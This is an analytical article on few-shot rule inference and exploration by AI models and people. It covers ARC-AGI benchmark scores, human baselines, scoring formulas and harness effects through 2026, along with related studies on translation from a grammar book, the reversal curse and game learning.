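Test-time training combines the two. For each new task, a program fine-tunes the model on that task's worked examples, often adding variants made by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and the model then answers the test question. The method is fair because the examples come with the question and the answer stays hidden. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) traces the method's use on grid puzzles to Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman in 2023.

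A model loses what it learned in context when the context ends. The next session starts from the same weights, so if a model worked out an intruder's habits during the night shift, that information is unavailable in the morning unless someone supplies the examples again or the harness has stored notes. Russin's team argues that flexibility and retention trade off even in a system that learns both in context and by changing its weights. When a network solves a task from context, it makes few errors, and because errors drive changes to the weights, it stores little. Similarly, when people work something out quickly in working memory, they generalise it well but retain it less well.

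### A puzzle with two answers

The best-known tests of rule inference are the grid puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet published with his 2019 paper on intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, usually about three, in which an unstated rule turns the input into the output. The solver gets two attempts to produce the output for a new input. The only prior knowledge needed is what children have by about age four, such as that objects persist and that things can be counted.

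Real grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns. This invented puzzle has one row, with 0 for black, 1 for blue and 2 for red:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 | 0 2 2 2 0 1 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 2 2 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| Test | 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 | ? |

In both examples one blue bar turns red. The rule might be "recolour the longest bar" or "recolour the leftmost bar", and both fit perfectly. On the test input they come apart. The longest-bar rule gives 0 1 0 0 2 2 2 0, and the leftmost-bar rule gives 0 2 0 0 1 1 1 0. (A third rule, "recolour every bar longer than one cell", also fits, and this test would not tell it from the longest-bar rule.)

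More careful study of the two examples will not help, as the formula for updating beliefs shows:

odds of rule A over rule B afterwards = odds beforehand × (probability of the examples under A / probability of the examples under B)

Each rule predicts the example outputs with certainty, so the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The choice therefore depends entirely on the solver's prior. A third example with a short bar on the left would show which rule is correct.

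An intelligence analyst has the same problem if an adversary's last two missile launches each followed both a leader's speech and a fuel delivery. The analyst can't test which event predicts a launch by arranging for only one of them to happen. An AI model may return a single confident forecast, so its user would not see that another rule fits the record equally well.

### ARC-AGI scores from 2020 to 2026

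The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 contest, in 2020, scored 20% by searching through combinations of simple operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models then grew more than 10,000-fold by early 2024, while the best score rose only to about 34%. Contest entries using test-time training reached about 55% that year, and a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88% in December.

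The old test was also flawed, because nearly half of it may not have required much insight. Entrants in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder to find by search. Many tasks apply several rules at once, or contain symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. In one task, the number of holes in a coloured rectangle indicates which shapes should take on its colour.

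The table combines figures from Chollet's team, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the online essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* and ARC Prize's score table. A dash means these sources give no figure.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium setting) | May 2025 | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| NVARC, contest winner | November 2025 | – | 24.0% | $0.20 |
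| Gemini 3 Pro | late 2025 | – | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with added harness | late 2025 | – | 54% | $31 |
| GPT-5.2 | late 2025 | – | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | – |

The test's makers regard scores below 5% as noise, so in May 2025 the best public models could not do these puzzles at all. Fourteen months later, one solved more than nine in ten. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date as evidence of a limit on AI. But the gains have not reached every model. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights, is small enough for an organisation to run on its own machines. In August 2026 it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2. An agency that has to keep its systems off the internet may be choosing among models of that size.

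### How well people do

The human average usually cited for ARC-AGI-2 is 60%. Johnivan (2025) reported it at the launch in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* repeats it. The figure comes from in-person tests in which 407 people worked alone at computers in a conference room, over 515 sessions of 90 minutes each. They received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. The designers kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. Performance varied a lot between people, but neither occupation nor experience with programming, mathematics or puzzles clearly predicted it.

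The average human score depends on which attempts are included. Chollet's team gives 62% for all the material tried out, 66% for attempted test grids in the final collection and 75% when it groups the results by task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* argues that all of these are too high for the 120 tasks on which ARC Prize scores commercial models, because the averages include easier training puzzles. On average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of those 120 tasks solved it, or 48 to 53%. The frequently quoted human score of 100% means only that each task was solved by at least one person.

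GPT-5.6's 92.5% is higher than all these averages, so on this test the best models now do better than a typical member of the public. The comparison isn't entirely fair to people. They had a fixed 90 minutes and earned a bonus for each solution, so they could earn the most by skipping hard puzzles, and the median attempt lasted only 2.3 minutes. But the designers had already removed the puzzles that people found hardest, which favors people.

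The essay also suggests that some tasks may have several equally good answers, which would lower anyone's score. Model scores now limit how common such tasks can be. If half the tasks had three equally good answers each, two guesses would succeed on two-thirds of those tasks, and the highest expected score would be 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 67%, or about 83%. Several models have scored higher, which they could do with that many ambiguous tasks only if they had learned which kind of answer the puzzle writers prefer.

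### The price of an answer

In 2024 the o3 preview scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at $20,000 per task. Researchers care about these costs because a program with enough computing power can try huge numbers of candidate rules and keep whatever fits, which is different from seeing the rule. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots each score against its cost. Johnivan gives a cost of $17 per task for the human panel, which covers attendance fees as well as solving puzzles.

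Cost has since become a weak objection. GPT-5.2 passed the lower estimates of average human performance at $1.90 per task, and *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a generally sceptical commentary from The Algorithmic Bridge, calls GPT-5.6's cost per task negligible.

For other uses, the models' method matters more than its cost. In their contest report, Chollet and colleagues describe the main advance of 2025 as the refinement loop, in which a system proposes a rule, checks it against the example pairs, corrects it and tries again. On one puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while the more thorough Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000. The loop works because the system can check exactly whether a rule reproduces the known outputs. Chollet and colleagues conclude that reasoning systems can reliably automate tasks that offer such feedback and that the training data cover well. Some work in cyber defence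 meets both conditions, since a defender can test a proposed detection rule on captured malware and on harmless files. There is no comparable way to check a theory about why an adversary has moved its submarines, however many tokens a model uses.

### Training on similar puzzles

The most serious objection to the scores is that developers have trained their models on the same type of puzzle, as Gemini's use of the right colour codes suggested. Chollet's team can't measure how much this has helped. Keeping the test tasks secret offers little protection if the public training puzzles closely resemble them. The scores for commercial models also come from "semi-private" tasks, which the foundation has to send to the companies' servers.

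Contest teams openly train on similar puzzles. The 2025 winner, NVARC, relied heavily on machine-generated puzzles, together with test-time training. Practice does not fully explain the results, since some programs solve puzzles without it. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only 4% of ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

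Each ARC task has its own rule, so a model can't answer by recalling an earlier solution, but after enough practice it learns the puzzle-setters' prior, meaning what sort of rule to expect. The 92.5% is therefore good evidence that current models can find a new rule within a familiar kind of problem, and much weaker evidence that they can do so in an unfamiliar kind, where they haven't been taught which rules are plausible.

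### What people bring to a few examples

For years, the standard evidence that people learn better than machines from few examples came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) showed people one example of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a standard neural network of the period and 8% for one designed to compare pairs of images. The researchers' own program, which represented each character as a sequence of pen strokes, was wrong 3.3% of the time, so a suitable prior about how people write was enough to match human performance.

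Human priors also have characteristic weaknesses. For *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent thousands of everyday prediction problems and trained networks to learn such problems in context. The networks reproduced human behaviour across 15 psychological experiments. Like people, they learned rising straight-line relationships faster than falling ones, and their estimates were too low when predicting beyond the range of the examples. About 75% of the invented relationships were straight lines. The researchers conclude that human learning fits the statistics of ordinary life, and they checked the invented problems against real datasets. However, a language model trained on human writing may invent problems that people expect rather than those typical of ordinary life. If the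 conclusion is right, people will also misjudge relationships that defy everyday experience, such as one that stays flat for weeks and then rises sharply.

Across several experiments, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield gave small transformers and 530 people the same rule to learn. Each person saw a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, with a picture in the centre, and had to press the correct digit. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the answer was always the digit three steps clockwise from it. Nobody told the participants this rule, but they could discover it from feedback or instead memorise which digit went with which picture.

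The researchers varied only how often the pictures repeated. The central picture was different in each of the 150 training trials in the most varied condition, while a single picture was central in 139 trials in the most repetitive one. The tests that followed distinguished the two strategies, because new pictures required the rule and old pictures with no copy in the ring required memory. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

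| Training | New pictures: people | New pictures: networks | Memory test: people | Memory test: networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures different | 85.7% | nearly 100% | 7.3% | chance |
| Mostly one picture | 17.0% | about 10% | 97.4% | nearly 100% |

People and networks responded to repetition in almost the same way, and a second group of 120 people confirmed the human result. By the end of training, the four groups of people were about equally accurate, at 86% on average, so a supervisor could not have told from training scores who had found the rule and who had memorised answers. When the ring contradicted what they had memorised, people and networks with repetitive training tended to answer from memory, much as the vision-language models did with three-legged birds. With a mix of varied and repetitive trials, 34% of people and 62% of networks learned both the rule and the individual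 pictures.

Training order affected people and the networks differently. People who saw varied pictures first and repetitive ones later did better on new pictures than people who had the reverse order, and they remembered the old pictures equally well. The networks learned one strategy in the first half of training and lost it in the second. The finding about people is less secure than the one about repetition, because it compares two groups of 50 and other orders of the same blocks made no significant difference. The paper's methods section also reverses the labels that its results use for the two orders, though its figures and discussion agree with the results.

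The participants had 120 to 150 practice trials, while each network trained on 640,000 sequences (5,000 steps of 128 sequences each). But the networks started from random weights, whereas the participants already knew what a picture, a digit and a clockwise step were. The networks were also tiny compared with a commercial language model, so the experiment is better evidence of how training data shape a learner than of what GPT-5.6 can do. It is still a reason to vary the scenarios when training analysts or models, since someone who has rehearsed one attack many times may have learned only that attack.

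### A language from one book

Learning a language from a written description is a more natural test than solving grid puzzles. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023) tests models on Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. Almost no Kalamang text exists on the web, so models are unlikely to have learned it in pretraining. The models received a linguist's grammar, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. For comparison, one of the researchers learned from the same materials.

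Each translation received a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short runs of letters it shared with a reference translation. The human learner scored 51.6 translating into English and 57.0 into Kalamang, while the best models of 2023 scored 44.7 and 45.8. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. Many readers took this as proof that a model could study a textbook and apply what it learned.

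Aycock and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested that interpretation by giving models the book's translated example sentences without the explanations, and the explanations without the examples. Nearly all the benefit came from the examples. A conventional translation program fine-tuned on those sentences did about as well as a language model given the whole book. Grammatical information helped more on other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was well formed.

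The models did learn something new from context, but mostly by matching examples. The human comparison rests on one person, who was not tested on the rules and the examples separately and may also have relied on the examples. These models are several generations old, so the result may not hold for current ones. A ministry that gives a model a new manual of procedures can still use the method, testing the model once without the rules and once without the worked cases to see which it depends on.

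### Stating a rule and using it

Models sometimes solve a puzzle without finding the intended rule, or state the rule correctly but fail to apply it. *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger et al., 2025) tested models on simple ARC-style puzzles and also had them state the rule in words. Given the grids as text, the best models matched human accuracy, but their stated rules relied on superficial features more often than people's did. Given the grids as images, the models were much less accurate, yet many of their stated rules were right, and they failed to apply those rules to the test grid. An officer who finds a model's explanation sound should therefore still check the action that follows from it.

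What a model can do with a fact also depends on whether the fact is in its weights or its input. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models could then say who Hawthorne was, but not who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the same sentence was in the input, models could answer both questions.

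In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave models matched information either in context or through fine-tuning. Models generally drew more flexible conclusions from facts in context, including reversed relations and simple deductions, although fine-tuned models sometimes reversed relations when the facts belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge. Fine-tuning can also produce surprising inferences. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. The effect was unreliable, especially in smaller models.

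Suppose an intelligence service learns that a front company owns a particular ship. If it fine-tunes a model on that sentence, the model may name the ship when asked about the company but fail to name the company when a port reports the ship. If the sentence is in the input instead, the model will probably get both right, but only while the sentence stays there. Lampinen's team partly fixed this problem by having the model work out in context what follows from each fact, including the reversed version, and adding the results to the fine-tuning data.

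## Working out an unfamiliar environment by acting in it

The solver of the blue-bar puzzle could not choose between two rules because no third example was available. In an interactive environment, a player can produce that example by trying something and watching the result. But the player also has to decide what to try and work out what the goal is, and every attempt uses time or other resources. A technician at an undocumented control panel and an analyst with a captured device are both in this position.

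The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 to test this ability. It consists of 135 small games without instructions. The best AI score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 99.9% in September. What that rise means for other unfamiliar situations depends on the games' demands, the foundation's scoring method and the software around the model.

### One game, step by step

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win and that it should reply with an action. Human testers received the same information, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

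One of the public games, cd82, has six levels and involves a container and paint. A player first explores by pressing keys to see what they do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a run in which Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had found by its fourth action that one key rotates the container, and by its sixth that another applies paint.

So far, each of these facts is about a single key. A world model, the player's internal account of how the environment responds to actions, has to connect them with the rule that the container's orientation determines where the paint goes. A player with that rule can predict the result of a key sequence it has never tried.

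Some experiments are more informative than others. Suppose a player wonders whether the paint lands on whichever side of the container faces down or always on the same side. Painting twice without turning the container gives the same result under both ideas, so the second attempt adds no information. Turning the container between attempts shows which idea is right. If each experiment rules out half of the remaining explanations, three experiments are enough to choose among eight (2³ = 8). A player who presses keys at random may repeat uninformative experiments dozens of times.

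The player also has to guess the goal. In cd82 the player has to recreate a pattern shown in the top-left corner, but no text on the screen explains this, and the only confirmation is that the next level begins. Once the goal is clear, the player can work backwards from the pattern to plan a sequence of turns and paint applications. If a result differs from the prediction, the player has to revise the plan or the rule behind it.

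Eight of 11 human testers completed all six levels of cd82, and two of the other three got no further than the second. Opus 4.7 scored 0%. Within six actions it had found what both keys did, but it never worked out how to use them together to copy the pattern.

### How the designers kept the games new

The foundation hired game developers to make games that require only knowledge almost everyone has: that objects persist and can collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar things, and they don't rely on the convention that green means "go".

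To check that two games differed, the team asked whether one program that solved both could be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. Automated players also pressed keys at random for a million steps, and they were not supposed to solve any level after the introductory one.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to score commercial models, and 55 are reserved for a contest and shared with only a very small number of partners. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and have few mechanics in common with them. The designers wanted to avoid the close resemblance between public and hidden puzzles that had weakened their grid puzzles.

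### How well people did

Members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, but the foundation's account of its human data gives 458 participants. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid about $130, plus $5 for every game completed. People could try each game only once, though they could restart a level. Successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes.

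The 100% that ARC Prize reports for humans requires only two successful testers per game, so its figures for the 25 public games give a better idea of typical performance. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of 14 finished the hardest. Across the 25 games, people completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). The hidden games are harder than the public ones, so the share was presumably lower there.

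### How the score works

The score rewards players for needing few actions. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human baseline h by the number of actions a that the model used, and squares the result:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them at no cost to its score. If the baseline is 10 actions and a model uses 20, it scores 25% and not 50%. The squaring penalises players who find the answer by trying everything. (The paper's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow 132%, but its text and ARC Prize's announcement both give 115%.)

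Later levels count for more, because they combine what the earlier ones taught. In a six-level game, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 6 a weight of 6, for a total of 21. Here is an invented run in which a model completes four of the six levels:

| Level (= weight) | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 25 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 200 |
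| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 75 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 9% | 36 |
| 5 | 30 | not completed | 0% | 0 |
| 6 | 40 | not completed | 0% | 0 |

The game score is 336 / 21 = 16%. Even with perfect efficiency, this model could not have exceeded 10/21, or 48%, because a separate rule limits the score to the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average score across all games.

A low score is therefore hard to interpret without the formula. If a model completed only one level in every ten games, the first level of a six-level game, and matched the baseline's efficiency on it, it would score about 0.5%. ARC Prize also stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so some runs end before the model could have found a solution by chance.

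ARC Prize changed the human baseline, h, after the launch. At first h was the number of actions the second-best tester used on a level, and now it is the median among testers who completed the level. ARC Prize had noticed that in at least one level an early, blind choice could rule out finishing in the fewest possible actions, so a lucky tester could set a standard that skill alone would not meet. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that players could make up for a single weak level. If the second-best tester needed 8 actions, the median tester 12 and a model 16, the new baseline raises the model's level score from 25% to 56%. Across whole runs, ARC Prize estimated that the effect was much smaller, about half a percentage point.

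The median leaves out everyone who failed the level, so a typical tester does worse than the baseline, which represents a typical successful player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is plausible given how many attempts ended early.

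### Three ways to fail

When the test came out in March 2026, Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50% under the revised scoring. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic did not beat that top score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

To find out why, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded runs of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the normal test, so the analysis of that model relies on separate runs in which it was prompted to explain itself. It may have behaved a little differently in those runs.

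Most often, the models noticed an action's effect but did not work out a general rule from it. Opus 4.7 made this mistake with the container and the paint.

The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 interpreted cd82 as a game about sand and physics, and in one run a model treated another game, which requires combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout. Once a model had settled on the wrong game, it wasted actions testing moves from that game. Knowledge that is usually right misled the models, as it had misled the vision-language models shown three-legged birds.

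Sometimes a model completed a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus 4.7 finished level 1 in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleports the active character. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model had become more confident in its theory and kept clicking on each target. Officials who watch a new system handle its first unusual incident could be misled in the same way, because an incident can turn out well even if the system has misunderstood it.

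The two models failed for nearly opposite reasons. Opus 4.7 formed a theory quickly and kept it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, often including the right one, but did not commit to any. In a game based on mirrored movement, Opus recognised the mirroring by its fourth action, whereas GPT-5.5 named it and then went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. Both models scored close to zero, so this difference isn't visible in their scores, but an operator would need different safeguards against each kind of failure.

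### What the model may remember

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%, and in July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. According to The Decoder, Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human-level efficiency.

OpenAI replied on 29 July that Sol's low score was largely due to the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs and stores its notes. After every action, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could still see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each time. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold at most 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 actions, so the harness could delete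 the start of the level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI then ran Sol again, but kept its reasoning from one action to the next and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of the record. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. Sol also completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions.

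ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that it used a standardised setup without any company's special settings so that it could compare models fairly. Both positions are reasonable, because they concern different questions. ARC Prize wanted to know what a model can do with minimal help. It also had good evidence that human insight can enter unnoticed through a harness. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

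The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. For OpenAI's models, it preserves hidden reasoning between actions and uses compaction.

The choice made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on the semi-private games, by how much reasoning the testers allowed:

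| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its own memory features, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning setting. On the Standard harness, more reasoning usually helped a lot, presumably because the model had to reconstruct its understanding at each step. However, it did better with no reasoning than with a little, which ARC Prize does not explain. Much of the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore seems to come from whether the model could keep track of what it had already worked out.

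The Provider Adapter result is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, since the human participants could also remember their thinking from one move to the next, but the Standard result is better for comparing companies. The Provider Adapter setup, which produced the higher score, is also harder to audit because the tester can't see the reasoning Astra carries forward, whereas its notes on the Standard harness are visible.

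Even 62.7% is probably higher than a typical person would score. The average tester scored an estimated 48% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra was scored on.

### How Astra played

On the Provider Adapter harness at its maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels. On average it used 51.7% fewer. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after models learned to finish the games.

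Astra's notes suggest that it avoided the earlier failures by summarizing its observations briefly and, usually, accurately enough to plan with. Opus 4.7 had compressed its observations into a wrong theory, and GPT-5.5 had hardly compressed them at all. Astra used a shorthand, somewhere between algebra and computer code, to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it still had to make. One note lists the current lengths of several sliding parts, and another gives the order in which to extend and retract them.

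In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first built a program to find routes, then added combat rules and a model of how patrols move. It also wrote a tool that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen, automating the loop's revising step. Human testers had no computer to program and no notepad, so this result shows what Astra can do with tools and should not be compared with the performance of unaided people.

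The 96% also needs careful interpretation because ARC Prize paid people for finishing games, with a soft limit of 20 minutes per game, and not for saving actions. For them, pressing a key to see what happens was quicker than thinking for a minute. Astra could think between moves without a penalty. Testers would probably have used fewer actions if they had been paid for each one saved, so their action counts overstate how much experience people need.

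Comparing Astra with human testers by cost gives a different result from comparing them by number of actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 in computing, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses. Many of those attempts failed, so each success cost more than that, but the testers were still cheaper than Astra.

### Scores since September

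Other companies reached similar scores within weeks. These figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 91.3% | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 81.7% | 2.55% |
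| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October | 57.5% | 0.42% |

Astra's result was evidently not unique to one company. But the models fall into two groups, with almost no scores between them. Inkling 2 Small solves over 80% of the static puzzles, more than the average person, but makes almost no progress in the games. Part of the gap between the groups may come from the harness, since ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses and Astra's score differed by 37 points between them. Still, even Astra's worst result on the Standard harness, 17.5%, is three times the best score in the lower group.

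An organisation that has to use a smaller model because of cost or secrecy therefore can't assume that the model can explore as well as the leading models, even if it scores well at finding rules in fixed examples.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize called Astra's result a major milestone and a step change in what leading models can do, but it did not call Astra a general intelligence. It pointed out that the games are narrow in scope and format. Their goals are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, neither of which is guaranteed in the real world.

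The score also treats all actions alike. *ARC-AGI-3* defends this as a way to combine data, time, computing and risk in one number, arguing that fewer actions mean less exposure to danger. But within a game, a fatal move counts the same as a harmless one, apart from the extra actions needed to recover, and the player can undo many mistakes by pressing a key. An engineer who examines malware on an isolated copy of a network works under roughly these conditions because the copy can be restored, but a government that tests an adversary's reaction to an alert cannot restore the earlier situation.

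Another concern is that developers may have trained their models on many similar games, as they could with grid puzzles. ARC Prize foresaw this and made the hidden games differ from the public ones, but a company could generate its own games. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of training in *Game2Player*. They had AI agents convert 568 web games into training environments and play them, then trained a model with nine billion weights on the recordings. The model's average progress on 50 games it had never played rose from 14.3% to 31.2%.

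This result shows that training on many games produces a skill that carries over to new ones, so if Astra had such training, its success would be more than memorisation. But new games would then be less unfamiliar to Astra than to someone who rarely plays any. Jiang's players were also given the goal and a guide to the controls, so the study is stronger evidence that practice helps players carry out a task than that it helps them discover the goal and controls for themselves. No published evidence establishes how much practice of this kind Astra had.

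### Learning games in a brain scanner

ARC Prize measured its models against a baseline number. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, May 2026) compared people and models on the same games in more detail. It used recordings of 32 adults learning simple video games in a brain scanner. Each person played six games of nine levels, with 60 seconds per level. Coloured squares stood for the objects, and players had to discover what each colour did. The researchers then gave twelve such games to eight reasoning models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families.

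For each level, the researchers counted the steps up to the first win, which they called discovery. The models' discovery times were distributed much like those of humans, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's were the closest. Programs that learn each game from scratch, such as EfficientZero V2, needed far more experience.

People still won more often, in 1,303 of 1,728 level-instances (one person or model on one level), or 75%. The best model, DeepSeek V3.2, won 70 of 108, or 65%, and the smallest won 11%. Discovery times can be similar despite the models' lower success rate because a level that a player never wins has no discovery time. The models learned about as fast as people on the levels they solved, but too slowly to win the others.

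With only 108 level-instances, the 65% is uncertain by about nine points in either direction, even if we treat the levels as independent. They weren't independent, because a model had to win a level twice in a row before moving on, so a single obstacle could keep it from completing several levels. (The researchers trimmed the human records to imitate this rule.) The ten-point gap is therefore less certain than the much larger differences between games. People won 93% of levels in one game and 49% in another, and the models had the most trouble where they needed several intermediate steps or had to guide other characters.

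The models also had help from the software, which gave them a text listing each object's colour and position, so they did not have to interpret a picture. Their instructions described how such games generally work and gave hints on discovering rules. People played in a scanner with only a minute per level, while the models could reason at length before each move. It is hard to say which side these differences favour overall.

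After first winning a level, people completed it again in a median of 32 steps, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. The models' written reasoning showed that some repeated the exact route that had worked, even after describing a shorter one. This was less common in the larger Qwen models and nearly absent in DeepSeek's models. It resembles what Opus 4.7 did in ka59, where the model settled on a method after a success, before understanding why it worked.

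Botos's team also used brain scans to test how well the numbers inside a model, recorded as it processed a game, could predict a player's brain activity during the same game. The reasoning models predicted it about ten times better than the programs trained from scratch. The match came from how the models represented the state of the game, not from their planning. This suggests that people and models keep track of similar features of a situation, but it isn't evidence that they decide what to do in a similar way.

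### Why the studies give such different numbers

DiG-bench, a set of 70 games from August 2026, tests discovering the rules separately from using them. Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the games. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18, but it won 69 when the testers told it the rules, so nearly all of its failures came from not having worked out the rules rather than from being unable to carry out a plan. An agency with an older model might therefore achieve more by writing down how a system works than by buying a better model. This requires someone who knows how the system works, and in a new kind of emergency there may be no such person.

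At least one person beat each DiG-bench game, but this does not mean that people average 100%, so Opus 5's score of 71% should not be compared with that figure.

AI GameStore, from February 2026, compares models with typical players. Its 100 games are modelled on popular commercial ones and were generated by AI with human involvement. On most of them, the best vision-language models tested scored less than a tenth of the human average, and they took longer to play. They did worst in games that required memory, planning or learning how the game world behaves. The gap in scores is the largest in the four studies, but the models predate ARC-AGI-3, and the people may have known similar games.

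The studies disagree partly because they tested models of different ages, and scores rose quickly during 2026. But the same model also gets very different results on different tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 26% of the DiG-bench games and scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3, while Opus 5 won 71% and scored 30.2%. Both tests rank Opus 5 higher, but DiG-bench counts wins, while ARC-AGI-3 squares the efficiency, gives most weight to the last levels, and at that time erased the models' reasoning after each move.

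| Study | What the player receives | Human yardstick | Best model's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore, February | Popular kinds of game | Average score | Under 10% of the human score on most games |
| Botos and colleagues, May | For models, a list of objects and general hints | Success rate of 32 adults: 75% | 65% |
| DiG-bench, August | Games whose rules are withheld | At least one person beat each game | 50 of 70 games |
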